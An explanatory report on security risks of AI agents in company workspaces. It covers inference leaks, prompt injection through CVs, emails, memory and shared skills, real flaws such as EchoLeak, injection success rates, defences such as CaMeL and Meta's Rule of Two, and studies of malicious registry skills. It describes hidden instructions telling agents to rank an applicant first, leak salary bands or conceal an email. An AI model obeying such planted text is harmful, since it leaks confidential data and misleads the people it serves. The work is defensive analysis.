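FIDES offers one way to share answers drawn from private data safely, by limiting how much each answer can reveal. A second model with no tools reads the data and must reply in a fixed form, such as yes or no. The label on a yes-or-no answer records that it can carry at most one bit of information, and the company can write a policy that allows such answers to be shared.

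A one-bit answer reveals very little, but a series of them can reveal much more. Suppose the manager knows that a colleague's salary lies in a range $64,000 wide. Each yes-or-no question can halve the range, so six questions can narrow it to $1,000. Such a policy therefore needs to limit the number of questions as well as the length of each answer.

Averages have a similar weakness. If a five-person team's average salary is $60,000 and rises to $62,000 when a sixth person joins, anyone who sees both figures can work out that the newcomer earns $72,000 (6 × 62,000 − 5 × 60,000). Each average would look harmless to a person approving it. This risk helps justify Cloudflare's refusal to let the manager open a dashboard of averages.

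Kolluri and colleagues considered letting their agent ask a person to declassify data, but decided against it. They argue that whether private information should be released depends heavily on the situation, so a person should approve a particular action rather than remove the label altogether. The HR lead would then approve sending one average to one manager, and the payroll data would keep its restrictions for everything else. This is a sensible default, but the company still has to decide whether she has the authority to approve it, because permission to read salaries doesn't necessarily include permission to share them.

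### What people can work out for themselves

An agent can leak information even when every label is correct. Costa and colleagues note that FIDES controls direct flows of data but not what someone can infer from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent reads a confidential list of redundancies and then cancels three people's places at a conference. Colleagues who see the cancellations can guess who is on the list, even though the agent never shared it. Preventing all such inferences would mean barring an agent from almost any visible action once it had read something private, which the researchers consider too restrictive.

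An employee can also learn a secret using only sources he is allowed to read. His agent might find that the chief executive has met the same law firm four times this month, that the finance team has booked flights to a competitor's home city, and that someone has created a folder with an unexplained code name. Together these suggest an acquisition. Every resource is in his R(u), so the sharing rule lets him open the result and pass it to anyone with the same access. He could have pieced this together by hand, but he would have needed a reason to start and days of searching. The agent can do it in minutes while answering a different question.

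## How can text from outside misdirect an agent with company access?

Anyone can send a company an email, a support ticket or a job application, and an agent with an employee's permissions may read it. If the text contains instructions and the agent follows them, an outsider with no login can in effect use the employee's access. This is called prompt injection, and nobody has yet found a reliable way to prevent it.

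### Why a model confuses data with instructions

Suppose a recruiter asks her agent to summarise 60 job applications. The harness joins the company's context, the screening skill, her request and the applications into one sequence of tokens, and the model processes all of it the same way. One applicant has hidden an instruction in his CV for AI systems to rank him first, written in white text on a white page. The recruiter can't see the instruction, but the model receives it with the rest of the CV.

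Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that models cannot reliably use an instruction's source to determine how much weight it deserves. An attack is less likely to work if the harness marks where each CV begins and ends, or if developers train models to give such material less authority. But the markers are only text that the model has to interpret, as is a line in the screening skill telling it to ignore instructions in CVs.

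Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a similar attack on databases in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for something like a surname. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the program's own command separately from the user's text, so that the database never runs that text as a command. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that no comparable check works for natural language, which has no fixed structure to test against.

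A company would want its agents to follow some of the instructions they read. If a client sends a recruiter a form with notes on how to complete it, she wants her agent to follow the notes. To tell such notes from an attack, the agent has to work out what she would want, but a skilled attacker writes instructions that look like ones she would want followed.

### Three conditions for stealing data

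Willison argues that an attacker can steal data through an agent that can access private data, read text the attacker could have written, and send information out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

The recruiter's agent has all three. It searches internal files for each job's salary band, reads CVs from strangers, and emails applicants. An applicant could therefore add a line to a CV telling the agent to include the whole department's salary bands in its reply. This access is normal for her job, and the agent would be much less useful without it.

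Willison notes that, besides email, any tool that makes a web request can send data out, even one that only loads an image or offers the user a link to click. The Cowork flaw of January 2026 let files leave through an address that the sandbox had to allow. A single connector can also meet all three conditions. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP connector, which could read bug reports from strangers, open private code and publish changes.

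Delegated access does not help here, because the agent is using the recruiter's permissions and she is allowed to read the salary bands. The agent is again a confused deputy, this time acting for someone outside the company.

Willison's conditions concern data theft. An attacker who wants to cause damage needs only an agent that reads text the attacker wrote and can change something. For example, an agent that updates supplier records could replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's without sending any data out.

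### What a company workspace adds

A private chat assistant connected to one person's email can meet the same conditions, but a company workspace gives attackers more ways in. Text from outsiders reaches it through tickets, invoices, call transcripts, calendar invitations and bug reports, and each new connector may add another source. The attacker doesn't have to know which company he is attacking. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports the model's safety tests, Anthropic warns that a single attack on a public web page can compromise any agent that processes it.

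Company data is also worth more than personal data. A private user's inbox may contain his bank statements, while a salesperson's agent may be able to read the contract terms of every customer in her region.

Misdirection is harder to catch in jobs that run unattended. If an agent triages tickets overnight, no one is there to notice that it has started searching the customer database for something unrelated. An attacker can also try again every night by sending another ticket.

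Finally, hostile text can spread because agents read one another's work. Suppose the recruiter's agent copies a hostile line from a CV into its summary, and the next day the hiring manager's agent reads that summary to plan interviews. The line is now in a company workspace document with a colleague's name on it, so a person or filter looking for text from strangers would probably not check it. Agents would be even more likely to obey hostile instructions inside a skill, because they load skills in order to follow them.

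Stored memory can prolong an attack in a similar way. IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* describes attacks that plant a false fact or an instruction in an assistant's long-term memory, where it may sit unused for weeks until an unrelated conversation brings it up. A company investigating a strange payment may therefore have to search months of old sessions for the email that caused it. David Kasabji of the security company Conscia told the magazine that researchers, rather than criminals, are behind most demonstrations so far.

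### EchoLeak and later cases

The best documented case in an enterprise assistant is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using an employee's emails and files. An attacker only had to send the employee an email. If she later asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve that email, Copilot could send confidential material from her messages and files to the attacker, even if she had never opened the email or clicked on anything.

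Reddy and Gujral describe how the attack combined gaps in three defences: a classifier meant to detect injections, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and an allowlist of web addresses. Researchers at Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, and the public learned of it in June. Customers did not have to install anything, but for about four months they had no way of knowing that they were exposed.

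Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used EchoLeak in a real attack. This is not conclusive, because the attack told Copilot not to mention the email, so a victim would have seen nothing suspicious. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of injection causing concrete data theft in a production system. But Willison's list of similar demonstrations against commercial products begins in April 2023, so their claim holds at most for attacks that need no click.

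Similar flaws have kept appearing in 2026. In June, Varonis Threat Labs disclosed SearchLeak, another flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. One click on a link to a genuine Microsoft address could have exposed an employee's emails, calendar details and indexed files, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). Microsoft called the flaw critical but scored its severity at 6.5 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. Microsoft fixed it and reported no evidence of malicious use, according to The Next Web. Varonis advised customers to let Copilot index less content, which would limit what an attacker could reach through the next flaw.

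In August, *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (Mascellino, 2026) reported a flaw in Rovo, the assistant of the workplace software company Atlassian. A single crafted link could make Rovo send out company data. Atlassian fixed the flaw.

Willison observes that vendors usually respond to such reports by closing the route through which the data left. That stops the attack, but the model may still follow the next hostile instruction it reads. Company workspaces are also meant to let customers combine connectors from several suppliers, and a vendor can't close the routes that those combinations create.

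Researchers found all three of these flaws before any known attack. But in August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing injection tools to target AI agents.

### How often attacks succeed

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures on injection. The table shows its results for Claude Opus 5 with extended thinking, where the model reasons at length before it acts. In each scenario, an attacker repeatedly tries to misdirect the agent while it works on a task.

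| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, model alone | Scenarios with a success, model alone | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios with a success, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Using a browser in Claude Cowork | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

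In the first two rows, the safeguards are probes that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. The Cowork row adds a classifier that can block a dangerous action, and Anthropic calls the combination auto mode. Cowork always runs the probes, but Anthropic left out the rate for probes alone. The rate for an employee who has not turned on auto mode is therefore somewhere between the two figures in that row.

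Opus 5 is much harder to misdirect than Opus 4.8, the previous model in the series. In the same browser test, attacks on Opus 4.8 without safeguards succeeded 31.5% of the time. General ability alone does not explain the improvement. Attacks on Mythos 5, another recent Claude model, succeeded almost as often as those on Opus 4.8, at 29.7%, while Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate at 0.93%. A company that switches models to save money or get better results may change its exposure to injection without realising it.

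Anthropic used a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan to compare its models with those of other developers. It builds on a public competition run by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in which participants tried to make agents leak data, destroy it or move money. The benchmark replays 1,130 attacks that worked on several models.

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
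| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 43.9% |

This ranking is not independent, because Anthropic ran the comparison and was one of the developers that worked with Gray Swan on the benchmark. However, Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include such safeguards. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which it describes as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. But in a jailbreak, the user is usually the one trying to get around the model's rules, so this doesn't establish how well Astra resists instructions in a stranger's email.

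These rates have changed quickly. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of cases when the model operated a computer through its screen, and in 57.1% with safeguards on. The same model resisted every attempt in a restricted coding environment. An injection rate for a model therefore means very little without the setting, the safeguards and the number of attempts.

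### Why a low rate may not be enough

An attacker needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

On the Gray Swan benchmark, single attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. For Opus 5, with a rate of 0.2%, the chance is still about 86%. Keeping the chance below 1% over 1,000 attempts would require a rate of about one in 100,000. An attacker can make 1,000 attempts by sending one email to each employee of a medium-sized company.

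Anthropic's figures show that real attempts are not independent. If every attempt in the coding test had the same 0.56% chance of success, 200 attempts at each of the 40 scenarios would be expected to breach about 27 of them, but they breached only 13. In the computer test, all the successes came from one of the 14 scenarios, which works out to about 15 successes in 200 attempts at that scenario.

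So attacks always fail on some tasks and succeed repeatedly on others. A company whose agents do only the first kind of task is safer than the formula implies. But if its invoice job is the second kind, an attacker who discovers this can keep exploiting it, and the company could not have seen the risk from the average rate.

Anthropic adds that its tests favour the attacker, who can practise on the exact scenarios. A real attacker usually doesn't know how a target company has set up its agents, and a thousand strange emails may attract attention. But anyone can subscribe to the same commercial product and practise on it privately before sending any emails.

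A score of zero also leaves some doubt. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* takes its headline from the Cowork result. Counting the runs without extended thinking, Opus 5 in auto mode withstood 2,580 attempts. If the true success rate were 0.12% and attempts were independent, a test of that size would still record no successful attacks about one time in 20, and an attacker with 1,000 attempts would have a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. The result is impressive, but it covers only the attacks that one company's testers thought of. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

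### What training and filters contribute

Training can make a large difference, as the drop from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 suggests. Developers can collect successful attacks and train the model to resist them, but *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection may contain the same attack many times in different words, so the number of attacks a vendor advertises may be a poor guide to how useful its collection is.

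Filters vary just as much. In an earlier browser test by Anthropic, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time with no safeguards, 7.6% with its original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Auto mode's design is sounder because an attack has to get past two layers, one that inspects what comes in and one that inspects what goes out. But the Cowork test counts only attacks, not how often the classifier blocks something the employee wanted, which would matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to turn it on.

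Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because in web security that is "very much a failing grade". He reasons that attackers will adapt by finding the 5% of attempts that get through and sending more of those. The best current results are far better than 95%, but his argument still applies to any filter that attackers can test against.

### Limiting what an injection can do

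The alternative is to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit what they can achieve. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) proposes a general rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

The ticket workflow from earlier comes close to meeting this rule, since its model can only choose an urgency level and a team. A hostile ticket could cause the model to mark it as urgent, but it couldn't make the workflow search the customer database, because the model that reads the ticket has no tool for that. This restriction also means the workflow can only triage tickets. If a customer asks for a copy of his last invoice, a general agent could send it, while the workflow can only pass the ticket to a person.

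Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this trade-off. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so they ask which limited agents would still be useful. Limited agents are a poor fit for companies that bought a workspace so that employees could ask for anything. But a company could use them for the jobs that read the most outside text and keep the general agent for internal work.

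#### Planning before reading

CaMeL, a 2025 system, is designed to preserve more flexibility by separating the plan from the data. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a privileged model receives only the user's request and writes the plan, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools.

For the recruiter's request to invite suitable applicants to interview, CaMeL might work like this:

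1. The privileged model writes a short program: read each CV, extract the years of experience, compare them with the job's requirements, and draft an invitation to those who qualify.
2. The quarantined model reads a CV and returns the number of years. If the CV also asks for salary bands, nothing happens, because the program has no step that fetches them.
3. A custom interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from.
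4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the company's policy. If an email address came from inside a CV, for instance, the policy could forbid sending internal documents to it.

The fourth step is necessary because an attacker who can't change the plan can still corrupt a value, such as a recipient's address or a file name. Outright lies are harder to deal with. If the CV leads the quarantined model to report 20 years of experience instead of two, the program will invite the applicant. This is a nuisance for the recruiter, but dishonest CVs caused her the same problem before she had an agent.

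CaMeL cannot do tasks whose steps can be learned only from untrusted text, such as "Read the client's email and do what she asks." Office workers often give instructions like this. The privileged model can't plan the work without reading the email, but reading it would end the model's separation from untrusted text.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, the benchmark Microsoft used for FIDES, with "comparable task performance". That could still mean slightly worse performance, and AgentDojo's tasks are tidier than office work. A company would probably lose more performance, depending on how many of its requests resemble the client's email.

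Someone also has to write CaMeL's policies. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends CaMeL for enterprises that cannot retrain the models they use. The paper notes that a sandbox that permits email will let an agent send a plausible message full of confidential data, whereas CaMeL can check where the contents came from. It also warns that CaMeL's plans are written in a restricted form of Python, whose features make it difficult to give strong guarantees about how data flows.

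#### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a rule for people who configure agents, and it needs no special interpreter. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task requires all three, a person should approve the agent's actions, or the company should have another reliable check.

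Meta based the rule partly on Willison's conditions, but its third property is wider because it includes changing data as well as sending it out. The rule therefore also covers changing the supplier's bank details. The recruiter could satisfy the rule in three ways.

| Property removed | What her agent still does | What she loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | Searches internal files and emails applicants | The agent cannot read CVs |
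| Private data | Reads CVs and emails applicants | She looks up salary bands and internal notes herself |
| Acting or communicating | Reads CVs and internal files, and writes drafts | She checks and sends every email |

The option in the last row is probably best for the recruiter, since reading a draft takes less time than writing it. For a programmer's agent that has to change hundreds of files, removing the outside text may be better. Meta suggests admitting only data from known authors and letting people correct the filter's mistakes. In a shared workspace, the filter needs to check where the text originally came from as well as who last wrote the file, because the summary of CVs has the recruiter's name on it but includes text from strangers.

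An agent's configuration can also change partway through a session. In Meta's example, an agent first searches the internet without access to private data, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Cloudflare OS can similarly block writes after an agent reads sensitive data. The order of these steps matters less than whether outside text can ever reach an agent that has both private data and a way to act on it.

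Meta does not report how much useful work the rule prevents, and it acknowledges that the rule leaves some dangers in place. A misdirected agent with only two of the properties can still give the recruiter a false summary, and she may approve a draft without reading it. The rule works least well for background jobs, where asking for approval is disruptive or nobody is awake to give it. An agent that answers customers overnight reads strangers' messages, looks up their accounts and sends replies, so the company would have to hold the replies until morning or restrict what the agent can look up and send.

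## What happens when a shared skill is faulty or malicious?

A company can make its agents wary of a stranger's email, but its shared skills are useful only if agents follow them. A mistake or malicious instruction in a shared skill therefore looks to an agent like any other company instruction, and it reaches the agent of every employee who uses the skill.

### Why a skill is riskier than a document

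Suppose the finance department's written guide to forecasting contains a wrong rule. An employee who reads it may notice the mistake, or ignore the guide and work as she always has. If the rule is in a skill, her agent will probably apply it without comment, and she will see only the finished forecast. A skill can also contain scripts, which the agent may run with whatever access it has. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), a study of the public skill registry ClawHub, describes an installed skill as "part of the agent's effective program".

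People also tend to approve a skill once and then stop checking it. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "consent gap" for the difference between what a user approves and what the skill does. It cites a December 2025 demonstration in which security researchers built a skill that was presented as a GIF maker but downloaded and ran ransomware. A good sandbox would block much of that attack, but it wouldn't stop a skill from misusing a connector the employee had already approved.

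A shared skill can go wrong because of an honest mistake, an outdated procedure, a harmful change by an insider, or a bad import from a public registry. These causes need different defences. A malware scanner, for example, won't detect an outdated discount rule.

### An honest mistake

Suppose 400 employees each run a forecasting skill twice a week, for a total of 800 runs. The skill counts a full quarter's revenue from every new contract, even one that starts in the quarter's last month. Contracts that start that late come up in 2% of runs, so the skill produces 16 wrong forecasts a week, or 208 in a 13-week quarter.

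An employee who runs the skill twice a week gets a wrong forecast only about once every 25 weeks, so it is easy to blame the odd figure on the customer.

If the same employees made forecasts by hand and got 2% of them wrong, they would also make 16 wrong forecasts a week, but the mistakes would differ. Two colleagues who forecast the same contract would often get different answers, and one of them would ask why. With the faulty skill, they get the same wrong answer, so their agreement looks like evidence that the forecast is right.

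Scattered mistakes also partly cancel out when someone adds the forecasts together. Suppose 16 forecasts are each off by $10,000. If the mistakes are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, the typical error in the total is √16 × $10,000, or $40,000. With the faulty rule, all 16 forecasts are too high, so the total is $160,000 too high.

Once someone finds the mistake, correcting one sentence in the shared skill fixes every later run for all 400 people. Without a shared skill, they would each have to change their own habits. But the correction doesn't fix earlier forecasts. After a quarter, the company has to find 208 wrong forecasts among 10,400, which is much easier if the workspace recorded the contract and the version of the skill behind each one.

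The correction also doesn't reach copies. If a sales manager copied the skill and adapted it for her region, her version still has the wrong rule. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* that copying is common among public skills. They found 2,538 groups of near-identical skills on ClawHub, and about a fifth of the groups contained copies by different authors.

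### Procedures that go out of date

A skill that was correct when written can also become wrong a few months later. If the finance department changes how it treats refunds in July, a skill written in June will keep using the old method. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) uses the term "conceptual drift" for a skill that still runs but no longer matches how the organisation works. Checking that the skill runs without errors won't reveal this, so someone who knows the new practice has to notice it.

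Evidence from public skills suggests that maintenance often tails off early. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the histories of 84,200 skills on GitHub. Of these, 58.5% were changed fewer than five times after they were created, and 83.1% of changes came within a week of the previous one. Skill authors seem to adjust a skill while it is new and then leave it alone. The study excluded skills with three or fewer recorded changes, counting the first version, so the share of rarely changed skills is probably higher than it reports. But some skills need little maintenance, such as instructions for converting a file format, which stay correct for longer than a discount policy.

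### Harmful changes by an insider

An employee who can edit a popular skill can influence hundreds of colleagues' agents. For example, he could add a line to the invoice skill that lets bills from his brother's company skip the usual check. An outsider who took over his account could do the same.

Anthropic's *Provision and manage skills for your organization* explains that in Claude Cowork, a skill that one employee shares with another stays off until the recipient enables it, but later versions reach the recipient automatically at the next use. Someone could therefore share a harmless skill, wait for colleagues to enable it, and make it harmful months later.

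### What the registry studies found

Anyone can publish a skill on a public registry, and employees may find it quicker to import one than to write their own. Researchers have examined several registries, but their headline figures differ widely because they count different things. A figure may cover vulnerable skills, which have unintended flaws that others could exploit, or malicious skills, which are written to do harm. It may also include every skill that a scanner flags as suspicious, or only those that researchers confirm are a problem by reading the code or running the skill.

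Liu, Wang and colleagues counted anything dangerous, whether or not the skill's author intended harm. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, looked only for malice, while Li, Guo and colleagues looked only for accidental flaws.

| Study | Skills examined | What it counted | Flagged | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 from two marketplaces, December 2025 | Malicious, careless or potentially dangerous content | 8,126 (26.1%) | Not tested by running the skills |
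| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 from the same marketplaces, January 2026 | Malicious behaviour | 4,287 (4.4%) | 157 (0.16%) |
| Li, Guo and colleagues | All 48,682 on ClawHub, March 2026 | Accidental flaws in the author's own code | 848 (1.7%) | 315 (0.65%) |
| Li, Guo and colleagues | The same | Outside software packages with known flaws | 1,555 (3.2%) | 47 (0.1%) that agent input could reach |

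#### Any dangerous pattern

Liu, Wang and colleagues collected 42,447 skills and kept 31,132 after removing duplicates and unusable entries. They used pattern-matching rules and a security tool based on language models to flag suspicious skills, then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge them. They estimated that 23% to 30% of the skills were vulnerable.

The researchers define a vulnerable skill very broadly. A skill counts if it installs a software package without specifying the version, and a legitimate tool for security testing may count too. When the researchers tested their method on 200 skills that people had labelled, 86.7% of its positive verdicts matched the labels. But the people used the same definitions, so the result does not show that anyone could exploit the flaws. The 26.1% is best read as the share of skills that deserve a closer look.

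#### Confirmed malice

Liu, Chen and colleagues ran 4,287 candidate skills in containers stocked with fake passwords and keys, then watched what each one did. Two researchers reviewed the 762 that behaved suspiciously and confirmed 157 as malicious. One was an email skill that secretly copied every message to an attacker. Over half of the malicious skills came from a single publisher who imitated known brands.

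The earlier study of the same marketplaces put 5.2% of skills in a category "strongly suggesting malicious intent", about 30 times the confirmed share. The confirmed count is a minimum, because each container ran for at most 60 seconds. The researchers checked a sample of 413 unconfirmed candidates and found that about 2% were attacks they had missed. Most of the rest contained code that had not activated during the test.

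The confirmed malicious skills contained 632 harmful elements. Of these, 84.2% were in SKILL.md rather than in code, so a reviewer who checks only the scripts would miss most of them.

A registry's own checks do not catch every malicious skill. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 400 confirmed malicious skills from a search of about 150,000 in seven registries. Of these, 262 were previously undisclosed and came from three registries that said they ran security checks.

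#### Accidental flaws that an agent can reach

An accidental flaw matters only if an attacker can get the agent to trigger it. Suppose a travel skill inserts a city name into a command that the computer runs. If an email to the employee contains code where the destination should be, the agent may pass it to the skill, and the computer may run it. The flaw lets an attacker use prompt injection to run code, even though the skill's author meant no harm.

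Li, Guo and colleagues reviewed all 848 skills that their tools flagged for flaws of this kind and confirmed 315. In a sandbox, they tried to exploit 22 flaws in skill authors' own code and succeeded with 21. Flaws in outside packages were far more common but rarely exploitable. Agent input could reach the vulnerable part of the package in only 47 of the 1,555 affected skills, and none of 14 sandbox attempts succeeded. The other skills often never used the package, or used a different part of it.

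The researchers then gave a live agent 200 of the 827 flagged skills they had not already tried in the sandbox, along with outside text containing a harmless test command. The command ran with 97 of the skills (48.5%). In 95 of those cases, however, the agent's own shell (the program that interprets typed commands) ran it before the skill started, so the skill's code made no difference.

The researchers repeated the 97 cases with a tool that passes text to the skill without using a shell. The command then ran in only ten, or 5% of the original sample, and all ten skills had a flaw that the researchers had already confirmed. A company may therefore reduce this risk more by changing its harness than by repairing skills one at a time. The agent used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current agents. In the pilot tests, the larger GPT-4o refused text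 that was obviously code, but the researchers warn that values resembling ordinary input can still get through.

### What this says about a company's own library

No published study appears to measure how often skills in a reviewed internal library are faulty or malicious. Liu, Chen and colleagues say their sample excludes private repositories and skills that companies distribute to their staff. None of the percentages in the table is a reasonable estimate for Ramp's Dojo or a Cowork customer's library.

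Malicious skills are probably rarer inside companies than in public registries, because employees publish under their own names and can lose their jobs. On ClawHub, a public registry, just 50 accounts published the 703 malicious skills that *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected.

Accidental flaws are different, because honest programmers can write the same unsafe commands at a company as on ClawHub. The consequences may be worse at a company, where skills often work with connectors to payroll or customer records. The registry studies also did not test for wrong business rules, so the forecasting skill would have passed every test in the table.

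Automatic learning can add another source of error. *SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) found that skills formed from an agent's past sessions can absorb harmful guidance even when every session succeeded.

A company could estimate its fault rate by picking 50 skills at random and asking the departments that use them to check every rule. Security staff could examine the scripts in the same sample. Publishing the results would give other companies the first figure of this kind.

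### Owners, reviewers and tests

A skill needs a named owner so that employees know whom to tell when it is wrong. *Knowledge Activation* argues that the person who discovers a fault is in the best position to fix it. In Cowork, though, employees can't edit a skill that a colleague has shared with them, so they depend on the owner to fix it. A skill published to the whole organisation also stays in Cowork's library after its author leaves, so the company has to remember to appoint a new owner.

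Ramp's Dojo and the skill repository that Anthropic recommends both put every change through code review. A security reviewer might notice a new line that sends data to an outside address but miss the mistake in the forecasting rule because the rule looks reasonable. Someone from finance should review that skill too.

Even specialists disagree when they review the same skills. Two experienced researchers in the ClawHub study separately judged all 848 skills with suspected code flaws. Their agreement score was 0.645, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Many of the disagreements were about who controlled a particular setting, which a reviewer inside the company could find out by asking.

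Tests before release can catch mistakes that reviewers miss if they include the right cases. If a rule goes wrong in 2% of runs, a test on 50 randomly chosen past forecasts has a 64% chance of including at least one affected case (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Raising that chance to 95% takes 149 forecasts. Deliberately choosing awkward cases is more efficient, such as contracts that start late in the quarter or customers who pay in another currency. The tests also need correct answers to compare against, which can go out of date along with the skill.

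Skills can include their own checks. The forecasting skill could include a step where the agent compares its result with the customer's last quarter and reports any large jump. In the sample from Huang and colleagues, only 35.2% of skills contained steps for verifying results.

### Fixed versions, expiry dates and rollback

When a company pins a skill's version, its agents keep using the approved copy until someone approves a new one. This protects employees from a sudden harmful change, but it can also preserve old flaws, especially in the outside packages that the skill uses. Among the ClawHub skills that depended on vulnerable packages, 78.3% had a flaw that was already public when the skill was published. Six months after the researchers' first scan, the vulnerable package had been removed or upgraded in only 1.7% of cases, although 55% of these skills had received some update. A company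 that pins versions therefore needs someone to check regularly that they are still safe.

The company could deal with forgotten skills by giving each one an expiry date, switching it off after six months unless its owner confirms that the procedure is still right. Anthropic's guide to rolling out Cowork similarly suggests that each department review its skills every quarter, merging duplicates and archiving old ones. At 16 wrong forecasts a week, a mistake that appeared just after a quarterly review could still affect about 200 forecasts before the next one. Owners may also confirm skills without reading them, particularly if they have dozens to review.

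A company can quickly roll back a skill if it has kept the earlier version, but administrators can easily destroy the history. Anthropic's course on governing skills warns that removing a skill from Cowork's library permanently deletes every version. An administrator who hurriedly removed a suspicious skill would stop the harm but might lose the evidence of who changed what, unless they had saved a copy first.

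### Limiting what each skill can do

The rule that an agent should have only the access it needs can also apply to each skill. The forecasting skill has to read contracts, but it doesn't need to send email or change customer records. Li, Guo and colleagues examined 264 confirmed code flaws and found that 46% were in skills that both read a secret and used the network. A single successful attack on such a skill could steal a password and send it out.

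Separate limits for each skill are hard to enforce when several skills share one session. An agent might load a slide-formatting skill and a payroll skill for the same report, and the slide skill's instructions would then reach a model that can read payroll data. Running sensitive jobs in separate sessions with fewer connectors gives a clearer boundary. Anthropic advises skill authors never to put passwords or keys in a skill, and to use a connector when the task needs a login.

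Plugins need particular care because they can contain more than instructions. They can also include hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points. Anthropic says that in Claude Code these hooks run on the employee's own computer, and it recommends reviewing them before making a plugin compulsory.

### What automated scanners miss

A scanner can check a library in minutes, but current scanners do not reliably distinguish malicious skills from harmless ones. In tests described in *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Cisco's skill scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. At those rates, a library with one malicious skill and 349 harmless ones would produce about 192 false alarms. Reviewers who must check that many will soon stop reading them carefully.

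A stricter configuration of Cisco's scanner had the opposite problem. It flagged only 1.1% of harmless skills but caught just 2.5% of malicious ones, according to *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026). The two configurations were tested on different collections of skills, so the settings may not explain the whole difference. Still, a company can't judge a scanner by its name or a single published score.

Scanners also disagree with each other. *After the Party* (2026) compared three of them on 61,990 registry listings and found disagreement on 23,702, or 38%. This is partly because useful skills often do things that look suspicious. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), a public science library, found that some rules regularly flag a skill for reading its own access key and contacting its own service, as it is supposed to do.

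Rerunning the scanner is also a poor way to check a repair. Huang and colleagues examined 876 changes that authors made to improve security. The number of serious warnings from Cisco's scanner fell after 15.2% of the changes and rose after 12.5%. Either many of the repairs did little, or the scanner couldn't detect them. Scanners are most useful for deciding what people should read first, and a company shouldn't treat a clean result as approval.

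### Openness and review in Cowork

Every company has to decide how easily one employee's skill can reach everyone else. If colleagues can share freely, good and bad methods alike spread within a day. According to Anthropic, the drawbacks of too little control are near-duplicate skills and "untested workflows spreading to teams that assume they were reviewed".

Cowork offers several ways to share a skill. Administrators can turn most of them off.

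| How a skill spreads | Who can use it | Who has to approve it |
|---|---|---|
| An employee shares it directly | The chosen colleagues or group | Nobody |
| An employee publishes it, with publishing set to "Open" | Anyone in the organisation who installs it | Nobody, though an automatic scan may apply |
| An employee publishes it, with publishing set to "Requires review" | Everyone, or the groups the reviewer chooses | An owner or another authorised reviewer |
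| An owner uploads it | Everyone, switched on by default | Nobody else |

Under "Requires review", the reviewer sees every file and the changes since the last version, and the author cannot alter the submitted copy during the review. After approval, everyone who uses the skill gets the new version automatically. But submissions by an owner, meaning an administrator of the company's Claude account, skip this review and go straight to the library, so an owner's mistakes get less scrutiny than anyone else's.

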